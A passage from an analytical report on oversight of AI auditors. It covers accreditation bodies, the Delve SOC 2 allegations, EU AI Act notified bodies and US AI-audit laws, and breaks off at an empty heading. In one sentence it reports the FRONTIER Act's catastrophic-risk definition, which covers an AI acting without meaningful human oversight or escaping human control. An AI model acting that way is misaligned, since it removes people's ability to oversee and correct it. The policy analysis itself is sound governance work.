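Until the end of 2025, IAF ran the arrangement for certifiers and ILAC the one for laboratories and inspection bodies. Global ACI, their successor, covers all of them. This may suit AI, because a thorough assessment could need a laboratory to test the model and a certifier to audit the company. The change may confuse buyers for a while, since older certificates can still carry the IAF mark.

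Mutual recognition spares certifiers from paying for a separate accreditation in every country. It also makes a lenient accreditor more valuable to them, because its approval counts abroad as much as a strict accreditor's. Peer evaluation is supposed to prevent leniency, but outsiders can rarely check whether it does.

### UKAS and the Grenfell cladding

UKAS, the British accreditor, also accredits certifiers in the AI market. A public inquiry has examined how it supervised the British Board of Agrément, a certifier of building products. In 2008, the Board issued a certificate for Arconic's cladding panels. The panels were on the walls of Grenfell Tower in London in June 2017, when a fire spread through the combustible cladding and killed 72 people.

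The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) found that Arconic had concealed from its certifier how badly the panels burned when bent into box-like cassettes. It also found the certifier incompetent and too willing to accommodate the manufacturers that paid it.

The inquiry criticised UKAS for assessments that lacked rigour. UKAS had not always followed its own policies or properly pursued the faults it found, and it had relied too much on certifiers to be candid. These failures fit lax oversight better than capture. The public learned of them more than 16 years after Arconic received its certificate, and only because a disaster had led to an inquiry with powers to demand documents and question witnesses.

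The inquiry recommended a single construction regulator that would also certify products. In February 2025 the British government agreed to create the regulator but not to let it issue certificates, because doing so would give it a conflict of interest of its own. Private certifiers therefore keep their role and still need supervision.

UKAS does use its power to suspend certifiers, as it did in July 2026 with TWI Certification, which certifies people's skills. According to the company's *Temporary Suspension of ISO / IEC 17024 UKAS Accreditation* (2026), it could not issue any UKAS-accredited certificates until UKAS lifted the suspension. That is stricter than most of the forest suspensions, which only stopped certifiers from taking new clients. One suspension can't show whether UKAS has become better at finding faults.

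### What DeepDelver alleged

Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, sells software that it promises will get companies through security and privacy audits quickly. Several of its best-known clients are AI companies, but none of the disputed reports concerned the safety of their AI.

Many of Delve's clients wanted a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls. A Type II report covers how well the controls worked over a period, often several months. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which writes the standards for these reports, stresses that SOC 2 is not a certification (Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (2026)). Accountants from other firms, rather than accreditors, peer-review the firms that issue the reports. Delve's clients could also get ISO/IEC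 27001 certificates, for which accreditors oversee the certifiers they have accredited.

In December 2025, a few hundred Delve clients received an email claiming that their reports were fraudulent and that Delve had left them in a publicly accessible spreadsheet. On 18 March 2026, an anonymous author who claimed to work for one of these clients published an investigation, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026). It alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions in advance and that willing audit firms signed them. It also alleged that more than 99% of recent clients had used one of two firms, Accorp for SOC 2 and Gradient for ISO/IEC 27001.

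*Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the cybersecurity research company IANS, summarises allegations that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports contained nearly identical text, including the same grammatical mistakes. All 259 Type II reports allegedly had the same conclusions word for word, including a sentence with a missing word.

Delve denied the allegations in *Response to Misleading Claims*:

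| DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's reply | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions | It gives clients a draft to edit, using auditors' templates; auditors test the controls and issue the final report | The auditors' working papers |
| Audit firms signed without checking | The firms are independent and accredited, and other platforms use them too | Repeat audits of a random sample of clients |
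| Clients adopted minutes of board meetings that never took place | The minutes are templates that clients must review and edit | Calendars and interviews with directors |

### How strong the evidence is

Identical wording alone proves little, since two companies with the same controls may well describe them the same way. Many of the leaked files were also drafts. In one row of the spreadsheet, someone had typed "g" as the company's name, and DeepDelver found a matching draft that included an independent auditor's report on "g". Nobody had audited such a company, but the file could have been a test of Delve's template.

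The final reports matter more. DeepDelver compared drafts with the versions clients later published, and reported that only the auditor's digital signature had changed in the report for one company, Ziina. The same was allegedly true of the other companies in the spreadsheet. If so, either the auditors tested hundreds of companies and never needed to change a conclusion, or they did not do the testing. Delve did not address this comparison in its reply.

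Another audit firm, Prescient, examined Delve's client Lovable, which makes AI software for building apps. DeepDelver acknowledged that Prescient's tests and conclusions were specific to Lovable, although the description of Lovable's security contained Delve's stock text. An auditor could therefore reach its own conclusions when a client used Delve's software, which weakens the defence that standardised frameworks explain the overlap.

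The prices would be another warning sign, if DeepDelver reported them correctly. Delve first asked for $15,000 for SOC 2 and eventually accepted $6,000 for SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the penetration test, that would have been only $30 an hour. A director of Gradient allegedly offered both audits for less than $2,000. Auditors in Gujarat also charged less than a proper audit cost, and many of them filed false readings.

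Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, later blamed a cyberattack and a smear campaign. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, he wrote that someone had bought Delve's service under false pretences and copied its audit tracking spreadsheet. He accused DeepDelver of fabricating claims and taking data out of context. His accusations are a reason to be careful with DeepDelver's interpretation, but his statement that the spreadsheet was copied from Delve makes it hard to dismiss as a forgery.

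Kaushik also apologised, writing that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards, halting any automation involved in auditors' work, and offering free repeat audits to all active clients. These steps are consistent with several of the allegations, but they are not an admission of fraud.

Technology companies began to distance themselves from Delve (Sherry, *The Delve scandal*), and the start-up investor Y Combinator ended its relationship with the company (Observatorio Global UDLAP, *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*). No court, accreditor or professional body appears to have ruled on the allegations.

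### An auditor that depends on a platform

Delve's clients could choose their own auditor or take one from its network. An auditor in the network has a stronger reason to be lenient than a certifier hired by a single client, because failing one Delve client risks losing the hundreds of others that Delve might send. Clients may shop for a lenient auditor without knowing it, because they choose the software for its speed and price and the auditor comes with it.

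This arrangement could easily spread to ISO 42001. Much of the evidence for a certificate consists of policies, risk assessments and minutes, which software can fill in from a template. Impartiality rules for certifiers should prevent a platform from writing an auditor's conclusions, but an accreditor would have to notice it happening.

IANS advises buyers to ask whether the auditor designed its own tests, what business it does with the platform, and how many clients it audits each year. Buyers can also pick five to ten security controls at random and ask for the evidence behind them, which would quickly expose fabricated records, such as those of a board meeting that never took place.

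### How the accountants' institute responded

On 1 February 2026, more than six weeks before DeepDelver's post, the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy published an article warning that promises of fast and easy reports threatened the credibility of SOC 2. In April it published another article and a podcast on the risks of working with software vendors.

In May the AICPA sent its peer reviewers an alert, described in Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. It asked them to check whether a firm finishes audits implausibly fast and how it uses outside platforms. If the risk looks high, reviewers may need to compare several SOC 2 reports, often about five, from different partners at the firm. Firms that produce identical reports, risk assessments and tests are not following professional standards. AICPA staff also planned to contact the leaders of upcoming reviews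 directly from 1 June.

The alert came about five months after the leak and about two months after the public allegations, much faster than the National Organic Program acted in most of its enforcement cases. However, the AICPA changed its instructions to reviewers without announcing action against any firm. The article does not mention Delve or Accorp. A firm that fails a peer review may have to revise its quality system or let outsiders review its work, but only a state board can take away its licence.

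Scape, a Delve client, says in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* that the AICPA had peer-reviewed Accorp. If that is right, the allegations raise the question of what the reviewers saw. They may have seen nothing wrong, since a copied report can look perfectly good on its own, and the alert warns that reading a single SOC 2 file is often not enough.

Comparing five reports should catch an auditor that copies whole sections, but it is much less likely to catch one that varies the wording and never reports a fault. If one honest audit in five finds something worth reporting, an honest auditor would still produce five clean reports in a row about a third of the time. A reviewer would need 14 clean reports before that chance fell below 5%. Software could compare all of a firm's reports at once, which is roughly what DeepDelver did with the leaked ones.

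Accreditors have been less visible. ANAB does not list Gradient among its recent suspensions, but Gradient may have had a different accreditor or none. No accreditor would be responsible for correcting an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate issued by an unaccredited certifier.

In October 2026, the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, launched a certification covering the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). If accounting firms carry out the assessments, the AICPA will be promoting the certificate while its peer-review program checks those firms. FSC was in a similar position when it both promoted its label and supervised the certifiers.

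## The EU AI Act: who approves the notified bodies

No law requires a company to buy an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a SOC 2 report. The EU AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024) does require an outside assessment of some AI systems before they go on sale, and usually only a notified body may carry it out. National authorities approve these bodies, and other member states and the European Commission can object. In July 2026 an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed several of these rules and postponed the duties that will create work for notified bodies.

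### Which systems need an outside assessment

Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The provider of a high-risk system must show that it meets requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Most of these providers may judge this for themselves. Larkfield's hypothetical hiring software is high-risk, because employment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but Larkfield would check its own quality system and technical documents, sign a declaration and start selling without a notified body reviewing the software.

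| AI system | Who assesses it under Article 43 |
|---|---|
| Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation, emotion recognition | The provider, if it fully applies recognised standards; otherwise a notified body |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure | The provider |
| AI in products under 11 EU laws, such as those on medical devices, lifts and toys | Usually a notified body, though some product laws let the provider rely on standards instead |
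| AI in machinery, cars and aircraft | Nobody under the AI Act; separate product laws apply |

The recognised standards for biometric systems are either European technical standards that the Commission has accepted as a way to meet the law or specifications that it adopts itself. The standards were still unfinished in early 2026, so a provider of emotion-recognition software would need a notified body for now, but could do without one once they exist. A certifier considering hiring biometrics specialists therefore can't be sure that it will have any clients in a few years.

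AI in a product is high-risk only if the AI is a safety component or is itself the product, and the law covering that product requires an outside assessment. The law on medical devices exempts most custom-made devices from outside assessment. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that custom-made software that guides life-or-death treatment can therefore escape the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The 2026 amendments do not close this gap.

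They do settle another question that Jacobs and colleagues raised. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it applies standards, and on a strict reading of the original Act, AI in those products would not have been high-risk. Under the new text it is high-risk, but the manufacturer can still skip the notified body if it also applies standards that cover all the AI requirements.

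Two more rules keep the market small. A system already on sale when the duties begin needs no assessment unless its design changes significantly, so providers have a reason to launch early. The general-purpose models behind chatbots fall under separate rules, which the Commission enforces itself without assessments by notified bodies.

### From application to designation

Each member state must have at least one notifying authority, which assesses, approves and monitors notified bodies. Article 28 lets the state delegate the assessment and monitoring to its national accreditor. The authority may not offer consultancy commercially or carry out the kind of assessments that notified bodies sell. Officials who assess an application may not decide on it.

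Under *Article 29*, a certifier applies to the authority in the country where it has its legal seat and lists the types of AI system it considers itself competent to assess. It encloses a certificate from the national accreditor if it has one. If not, it must give the authority all the documents needed to verify that it meets the requirements and to monitor it afterwards.

Accreditation means that a second organisation, besides the government office, checks a certifier's competence, and other accreditors evaluate that organisation every four years. If a certifier relies on documents instead, the government office may be the only one to check. The Act requires that office to have enough qualified staff but does not provide for regular outside reviews of its work.

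Under Article 31, a notified body must be independent of the provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It must not help design or market high-risk systems, or advise on them. It must always have staff available who know the relevant types of AI, and enough in-house expertise to judge any subcontractor's work. These rules ban a stake in the client's product, but they don't stop a notified body from depending on the client's fees.

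If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states under Article 30. They have two weeks to object if the certifier is accredited and two months if it relied on documents instead. If anyone objects, the Commission consults those involved and decides whether the designation is justified. Officials in another country could notice a missing document within two weeks, but they would hardly have time to assess a team of AI auditors themselves.

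If the authority has good reason to think that a notified body no longer meets the requirements, it must investigate, and it can restrict, suspend or withdraw the body's designation. Existing certificates can stay valid during a suspension, for example if the authority confirms within a month that they pose no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority must also have any improperly issued certificates suspended or withdrawn. This goes further than most of the forest suspensions, at least on paper.

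The European Commission can also investigate a notified body's competence and ask the member state to act, according to *Article 37*, a page of the Commission's online guide to the Act. If the state does nothing, the Commission can suspend, restrict or withdraw the designation itself, so a lenient government can't protect a bad notified body indefinitely. But the Commission investigates only when it has reason for doubt, and the Act sets no schedule for it to visit notified bodies.

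### Trying several notified bodies

The provider pays its notified body and normally chooses it, from any member state. Annex VII of the Act, which describes the assessment by notified bodies, bars a provider from trying several at once, as Larkfield did in the earlier numerical example. The provider must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with any other notified body. The 2026 amendments extended the part of Annex VII on quality systems, including this declaration, to AI in products.

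Article 45 deals with applications made to one notified body after another. A notified body that refuses, suspends or withdraws an approval must inform the others, so the next auditor should learn of a refusal even if the applicant doesn't disclose it. The US organic rule relies on the applicant to disclose earlier refusals.

A provider can still avoid a refusal by withdrawing its application in time. Suppose the maker of an emotion-recognition system realises from the auditors' questions that they are about to refuse. It can withdraw, rewrite a few documents, apply elsewhere and argue that this is no longer the same application. The first notified body then has no refusal to report. Article 45 also requires notified bodies to share relevant information about negative results, and a conscientious one might take that to include this case, but the rule could be much clearer. Under the US organic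 rule, the applicant would have to disclose the first application even though it was withdrawn. The EU's 2017 medical device regulation requires manufacturers to declare withdrawn applications as well as refusals, and notified bodies must tell each other about withdrawals.

Once standards for biometric systems exist, a provider that has been refused certification could say that it now fully applies the standards and assess itself, instead of looking for a more lenient auditor. Article 43 doesn't appear to rule this out. The notifying authority would know about the refusal, because notified bodies must report refusals to it, but it would have to pass the information to the officials who check products on the market.

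### Choosing a lenient country

A certifier must apply to the authority in the country where it has its legal seat, but large certification companies have subsidiaries across the EU and can choose which one applies. A certificate from any notified body counts in every member state, so a lenient authority could attract certifiers, and those certifiers could attract clients from across the EU. The country would gain jobs and fees, while most of the people harmed by a bad assessment would live elsewhere. Its government would therefore have a motive to let certifiers capture the authority, as well as a motive to neglect supervision.

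Objections from other states and the Commission's power to intervene make leniency riskier for a country. The AI Office's *MS nominations for Phase III AI Board Subgroups* also describes a standing group in which notifying authorities discuss issues related to notified bodies. The group could help them agree on how much AI expertise to expect, though it can't overrule a member.

The 2026 amendments added a list of codes that make each designation more specific. Some codes identify a product law, some a biometric use and some the underlying technology. An authority could therefore approve a certifier for medical devices that use rule-based expert systems without approving it for other kinds of AI. A designation that covers everything would be easy to notice, and other states could ask what expertise supported it.

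Even with these checks, the home country's officials assess the certifier largely on their own. The EU ended that arrangement for medical devices after a scandal over breast implants.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone not approved for medical use. Its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier that PIP had hired to assess its quality system and the design of its implants. According to a 2017 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice on a German patient's claim, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never examined its business records or had the implants inspected. The French regulator uncovered the fraud during an inspection in March 2010.

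PIP deceived its notified body, so the certificate alone does not prove that TÜV Rheinland was careless. But the patient argued that checking delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone. The same kind of check would have exposed Randy Constant's grain sales. The court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, though it did have to act if there was evidence that a device might not comply. A notified body could therefore follow the rules for years without examining the records that showed the fraud.

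The response covered the authorities as well as the notified bodies. In 2013 member states and the Commission began joint assessments, in which officials from other countries and from the Commission join the national authority when it examines a notified body. Some notified bodies lost part of their scope or gave up their designation. The total number fell over the following years, though partly because of mergers and ordinary business decisions. The 2017 regulation made joint assessments a permanent part of designation and required every existing notified body to apply again.

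The AI Act, adopted seven years later, contains only some of these safeguards:

| Safeguard | Medical device regulation (2017) | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign officials help to assess each notified body | Yes | No |
| National authorities review each other | Yes | No, only exchanges of experience |
| Notified bodies audit clients unannounced | At least once every five years | Periodic audits, but no requirement for surprise visits |
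| Clients disclose earlier refusals and withdrawals | Yes | No, but notified bodies share refusals |

Some of the stricter checks on notified bodies for medical devices may carry over to the AI Act. Under the 2026 amendments, a certifier can apply once for designation under both the AI Act and a product law, and go through one combined assessment, if the product law provides for this. Officials could then examine its AI expertise during a joint assessment. A certifier that wanted to assess only biometric systems would not get a joint assessment, although its auditors would judge some of the most sensitive uses the Act covers.

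### Whether product procedures suit AI

For AI in products, the assessment follows the product's own law, with the AI requirements added. Jacobs and colleagues listed the procedures each law allows for each type of product and found that they often differ greatly from the one in Annex VII.

Under one common arrangement, a notified body examines a product's design, and the manufacturer then makes sure every unit matches it. Nobody has to audit how the manufacturer runs its business. This may be enough for a valve, which will work much the same next year. But an AI system may get worse as it continues to learn, or behave in ways nobody predicted from its design. Jacobs and colleagues therefore argue that a notified body should assess both the system and the organisation behind it, and keep checking after the sale.

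The original Act did not guarantee this. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal for the amendments, would have solved one problem and created another:

| Version | Assessment of the AI system itself | Assessment of the provider's quality system |
|---|---|---|
| Original Act, 2024 | Required | Only if the product law required it |
| Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Only if the product law required it | Required |
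| Final amendments, July 2026 | Required | Required, with continuing surveillance |

In an article finished in March 2026, Jacobs and colleagues warned about the gap in the proposal. The final text, adopted in July, addresses this part of their criticism by requiring both assessments. Manufacturers also gain less by choosing the product procedure that requires the least scrutiny of their organisation.

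Their other objections still apply. The classification of AI in products depends on laws mostly written without AI in mind. Providers that assess themselves, such as Larkfield, have to check their quality system only once and face no outside surveillance afterwards. All four researchers work for DAkkS, the German national accreditor, though they write that their views are not necessarily its own. More outside assessments would mean more work for accreditors, but readers can check the researchers' main points against the text of the laws.

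Jacobs and colleagues are more positive about the standards that accreditors apply to notified bodies, which they conclude are generally well suited to AI. ISO/IEC 17065 is the preferred standard for most of the relevant procedures. Where the preferred standard is ISO/IEC 17021-1, which is for management systems, auditors must also show that they know the product. The conclusion is reasonable as a judgement about what the standards cover, but it doesn't show that accreditors have assessors who can tell a good AI auditor from a poor one.

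### When the Commission chooses the auditor

Under the 2026 amendments, some providers no longer choose their own auditor. The AI Office, part of the Commission, now supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the provider applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body. The Commission can end the arrangement immediately if the body does the work inadequately.

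This is close to what the Rainforest Foundation proposed for forests in 2002 and what researchers tested in Gujarat. A notified body that wants more of this work has to satisfy the Commission instead of the provider. But the provider still pays the notified body directly, and the regulation doesn't require random assignment or repeat tests by a second team, so the Gujarat results may not apply.

Few systems are likely to qualify, and those are mainly biometric, because most AI in products stays with national authorities and most other high-risk uses need no outside assessment. An example would be a large platform that adds emotion recognition, unless it can rely on standards and assess itself.

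The AI Office also needs staff for this work. In its 2025 proposal, the Commission estimated that the office's new supervisory tasks and a testing programme for companies would require 53 full-time staff, 15 of them moved from other jobs. The amendments require the Commission to give the office adequate resources but leave the amount to the EU's budget process.

### The position in December 2026

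The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products. The amendments moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because standards were late and national assessment systems were slow to be set up. The Commission had reported in November 2025 that member states were late in designating both their authorities and the certifiers.

Article 35 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to publish an up-to-date list of notified bodies. That list is probably still empty or very short. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, wrote after the political agreement on the amendments that national designation procedures could start only once further EU and national rules were in place, perhaps in early 2027. It expected bottlenecks and differences between countries. The association had been giving similar warnings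 since at least October 2025 (Taylor, *Euro Roundup*, 2025). Its members would benefit from an easier route to designation, but its concern about timing is well founded.

Medical devices are a discouraging precedent. According to the European Commission's *Notified Bodies*, certifiers could apply under the 2017 regulation from November of that year, and the first designation came about 14 months later, in January 2019. If AI designations begin in early 2027 and take as long, the first notified body would start work in spring 2028, several months after the duties for biometric systems begin to apply. During those months, if the standards were also unfinished, a provider would have no lawful way to sell a new emotion-recognition system in the EU. Without joint assessments, the AI process may be faster, but it would also be less thorough.

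Under the amendments, a notified body that already works under one of the product laws may temporarily assess AI in those products if its existing designation involved a check of its independence and competence, including its knowledge of the relevant types of AI. An authority that approved a certifier to inspect lifts is unlikely to have examined its knowledge of machine learning, so the effect of this condition depends largely on how strictly officials apply it. The notified body must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

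The regulation is also unclear about how long the temporary power lasts. According to the preamble, the power runs for 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it about six months before the product duties begin. But the article itself sets only a deadline for applying. If an authority is still considering an application in August 2028, the notified body and its clients may not know whether the body can issue valid certificates.

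A shortage of notified bodies would affect the three kinds of failure differently. Providers would find it harder to shop around, because a notified body with a waiting list can afford to lose a difficult client. The notifying authorities would come under pressure instead, as companies with products ready to sell urged their governments to approve more certifiers quickly. An official who refused a doubtful applicant could be blamed for holding up an entire industry. If approved, that applicant could work for clients across the EU for years.

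Common guidance would help officials resist that pressure. In its November 2025 proposal, the Commission said it was preparing guidelines on the competences of notified bodies and the procedure for designating them. The guidelines do not appear to have been published yet, so the first authorities to receive applications may have to decide for themselves how much AI expertise is enough.

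## US laws and bills on AI auditors

On 9 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, under which the state will designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405, which sets up a public registry of AI auditors. Neither law requires any company to hire an IVO or an auditor. The EU, by contrast, decided which AI systems need an outside assessment before it set rules for the bodies that carry it out.

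In July, Illinois did the reverse by requiring major developers of frontier AI (the most advanced models) to have an independent outside audit every year under its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The article does not mention any state approval of auditors. If the state does not approve them, developers alone decide who is competent to do the audits.

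A bill in Congress, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would combine the two approaches. Large developers would need a yearly audit by a competent outsider, and the very largest would also need regular assessments by an IVO with a federal licence. The two California laws and the federal bill therefore cover four kinds of auditor:

| | IVO under SB 813 | Registered auditor under AB 1405 | Compliance auditor under the FRONTIER Act | IVO under the FRONTIER Act |
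|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the auditor | California's Government Operations Agency | Nobody tests competence; the agency registers auditors | Nobody | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Who chooses and pays | The client may do both | The client may do both | The developer chooses and may pay | The developer chooses; regulations would cover funding and conflicts |
| Who must get the audit report | The law doesn't say | The client | The developer; officials and the public get redacted copies | Government and developer at the same time; the public gets a redacted copy |
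| How the auditor loses approval | Suspension or termination, under procedures not yet written | Removal from the registry, after a chance to correct the fault | It has no approval to lose | Revocation, which any of six findings makes compulsory |
| Who must review the approving office | Nobody | Nobody | There is no such office | The Government Accountability Office, but mainly on the market for IVOs |

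### Designation in California

Until late August, SB 813 was more ambitious. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a non-profit that promotes private verification of AI, as the bill's source. The January version would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. The version described in July by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) still included the commission. Amendments on 24 August removed it, along with plans for the state to develop its own safety standards. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, welcomed those changes in a letter but still opposed the bill.

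The job now belongs to the Government Operations Agency, a general administrative body that includes the state's technology department. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending or terminating an IVO. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the tests and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they can assess the risks of AI systems, have enough technical experts and manage conflicts of interest.

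An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but not payment that depends on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but an IVO could still be lenient in the hope of a second contract, which was the main worry in the forest and fishery cases.

SB 813 is much less detailed on supervision after designation. It doesn't require the agency to visit IVOs, watch them audit or reassess them after a fixed period. The agency could still adopt the checks every two years that ISO/IEC 17011 requires of accreditors, because the law requires it to align its procedures with existing audit standards where practicable.

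Each IVO must send the agency and the Legislature a yearly report summarising the IVO's methods and disclosing changes in its funding and governance. The report doesn't have to list the IVO's clients or give the number that had serious faults. An official reading these reports could therefore notice that an IVO had taken money from an AI developer, but not that it had passed every client for three years.

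The agency must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors may object when one company proposes a standard that suits only itself. They are less likely to object to standards that make audits cheap and easy for all of them, so the safety experts will matter a good deal, but the law doesn't specify how many the groups must include.

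### What a California audit is worth in court

SB 813 might lead a company to hire an auditor voluntarily, because an audit could help it defend a lawsuit. If somebody claims that an AI system caused harm, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant to the case but not conclusive. For example, if a rejected job applicant sued Larkfield, the hypothetical maker of hiring software, Larkfield could present its audit as evidence that it took care, but the court could still hold it liable.

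The clause doesn't require an IVO to have carried out the audit. An auditor without a designation might therefore be able to offer Larkfield the same advantage in court, which would make designation less valuable and weaken the threat of losing it.

The Business Software Alliance pointed out that the bill didn't explain who identifies a standard or how a court should decide whether it applies to a given system. It also feared that companies would buy audits defensively, and wanted the law to state that the lack of an audit cannot by itself prove negligence. Under the final text, failing to comply with such a standard does not by itself create liability, but there is no equivalent provision for going without an audit.

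### A registry without an entrance test

AB 1405 has more force, because from 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a covered audit assesses the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. An audit against a voluntary standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 would probably fall outside the rule unless it also covered legal requirements.

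To register, an auditor pays an annual fee and supplies information including a description of up to 500 words, any accreditations it holds, the standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The auditor can redact trade secrets from its procedures. Registered auditors must be competent and follow recognised standards, but the law doesn't require the agency to test this before issuing a registration number. The agency must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement. But auditors must also show their number in advertisements, and a buyer who sees a state registration number may well assume somebody has checked the auditor's work.

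The auditor gives the client a report, which must describe the results, the faults, possible remedies and anything the auditor could not examine. The law does not require the client to publish the report or send it to the agency, so a client could commission three audits and show its customers only the best one. Auditors must keep their records for ten years, which would at least help an investigator reconstruct what happened.

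The bill's independence rules became weaker on one point as it moved through the Legislature. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's August 2025 analysis, *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), describes a version that barred an auditor from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars people from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the client could therefore give it a favorable audit and apply as soon as the work ends. The final law still requires a person who had real responsibility for the matter under audit to wait a year after leaving the client before auditing it.

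Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and an auditor may not punish employees who do so. The agency may investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. Before removal, it must give the auditor notice and a reasonable opportunity to correct the fault or contest the decision.

Licensed accountants satisfy most of the law's rules on reports and independence by following their own professional standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy, which had warned in 2025 that the bill could create overlapping oversight. The final arrangement reduces that overlap but relies on the profession's own system to catch bad audits, and the Delve allegations raised doubts about how well peer review does that.

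### Who pays for the registry

The agency estimated in 2025 that an earlier version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, including building the website, handling complaints and coordinating enforcement. The final law gives the agency different duties and two more years to prepare, so the estimate is only a rough guide.

Registration fees may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the system. To cover the whole estimated cost, 50 auditors would each have to pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year, while 1,000 auditors would each have to pay $5,000 to $10,000. The number may be closer to 50 at first, because California has no general requirement for companies to have their AI audited. The agency could keep fees low to attract small firms, but it would then need other funding or have to do less. It can spend the fees only after the Legislature appropriates them.

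SB 813 is vaguer still about money. Its final text contains neither a fee for IVOs nor an appropriation for the agency.

### Two layers of federal audits

The FRONTIER Act deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, serious misconduct by an AI acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping human control.

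A large frontier developer is one that, over the past three years, has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed it. The auditor would need relevant experience but no licence. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the audit's result.

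A developer could make the audit easier to pass by setting itself modest limits, as with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The government would issue minimum requirements for the frameworks, which should make this harder.

The bill is also unclear about how much of this audit the government would see. One clause gives the Under Secretary only a redacted copy, even on request. Another requires the developer to send an unredacted copy of any publication it has redacted. Congress would need to settle this, because the redacted passages are likely to contain the most useful findings.

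For a very large frontier developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, the bill adds a review by a licensed IVO. At least every six months, the IVO would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough and whether the company follows them. The review would also cover models that the company uses only internally.

If the IVO submitted a report on 1 March, the process would run as follows:

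- The report reaches the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
- By 15 March, the developer tells the IVO how it will correct any faults.
- Within a week of that answer, the IVO gives its opinion on whether the corrections are adequate.
- By 31 March, the developer sends that opinion and its own account to the Under Secretary, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

Sending the report to both at once improves on the California registry because the developer can't withhold an unfavourable report and hire another IVO. The developer could still press the IVO to soften a draft before 1 March, and the bill doesn't require the IVO to tell the government about such discussions.

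If an IVO learns that a favourable finding no longer holds, it must report this within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can order the developer to stop using the model.

### Choosing a federal IVO

To get a licence, an IVO would have to submit a plan setting out its tests and methods. The Under Secretary would have to find that every part of the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. Independence from the industry is broader than independence from a single client, but it is hard to reconcile with an IVO's reliance on income from AI developers. The regulations would have to cover funding disclosure and conflicts of interest. The check would include a "self-audit" of the IVO's own staff and leaders. The ban on payment by result appears in the clause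 on compliance audits, not the one on IVOs, so the Under Secretary would have to add it for IVOs.

The developer picks its own IVO. The bill has no rule on rotation and no system for assigning IVOs to developers, which some reformers favour. A developer also does not have to explain why it switched IVOs, though the Under Secretary would have both IVOs' reports and could compare them.

Few companies would meet the higher thresholds, so each client would be valuable. If six companies qualified and three IVOs shared them equally, an IVO that lost one client would lose half its income from this work. Forest certifiers typically had hundreds of clients, so offending one put little of their income at risk.

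IVOs would also use different methods, since each proposes its own. Fathom supports this, arguing that competing verifiers can improve their methods while the law holds them all to a single public standard. Competition may well produce better tests than a list Congress fixed in 2026. But developers will choose their verifiers, and in Gujarat competition among pollution auditors mostly produced low prices and false readings. A verifier with a better test for dangerous behaviour could lose business to one that is more likely to pass the developer's model.

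### When the Under Secretary must revoke a licence

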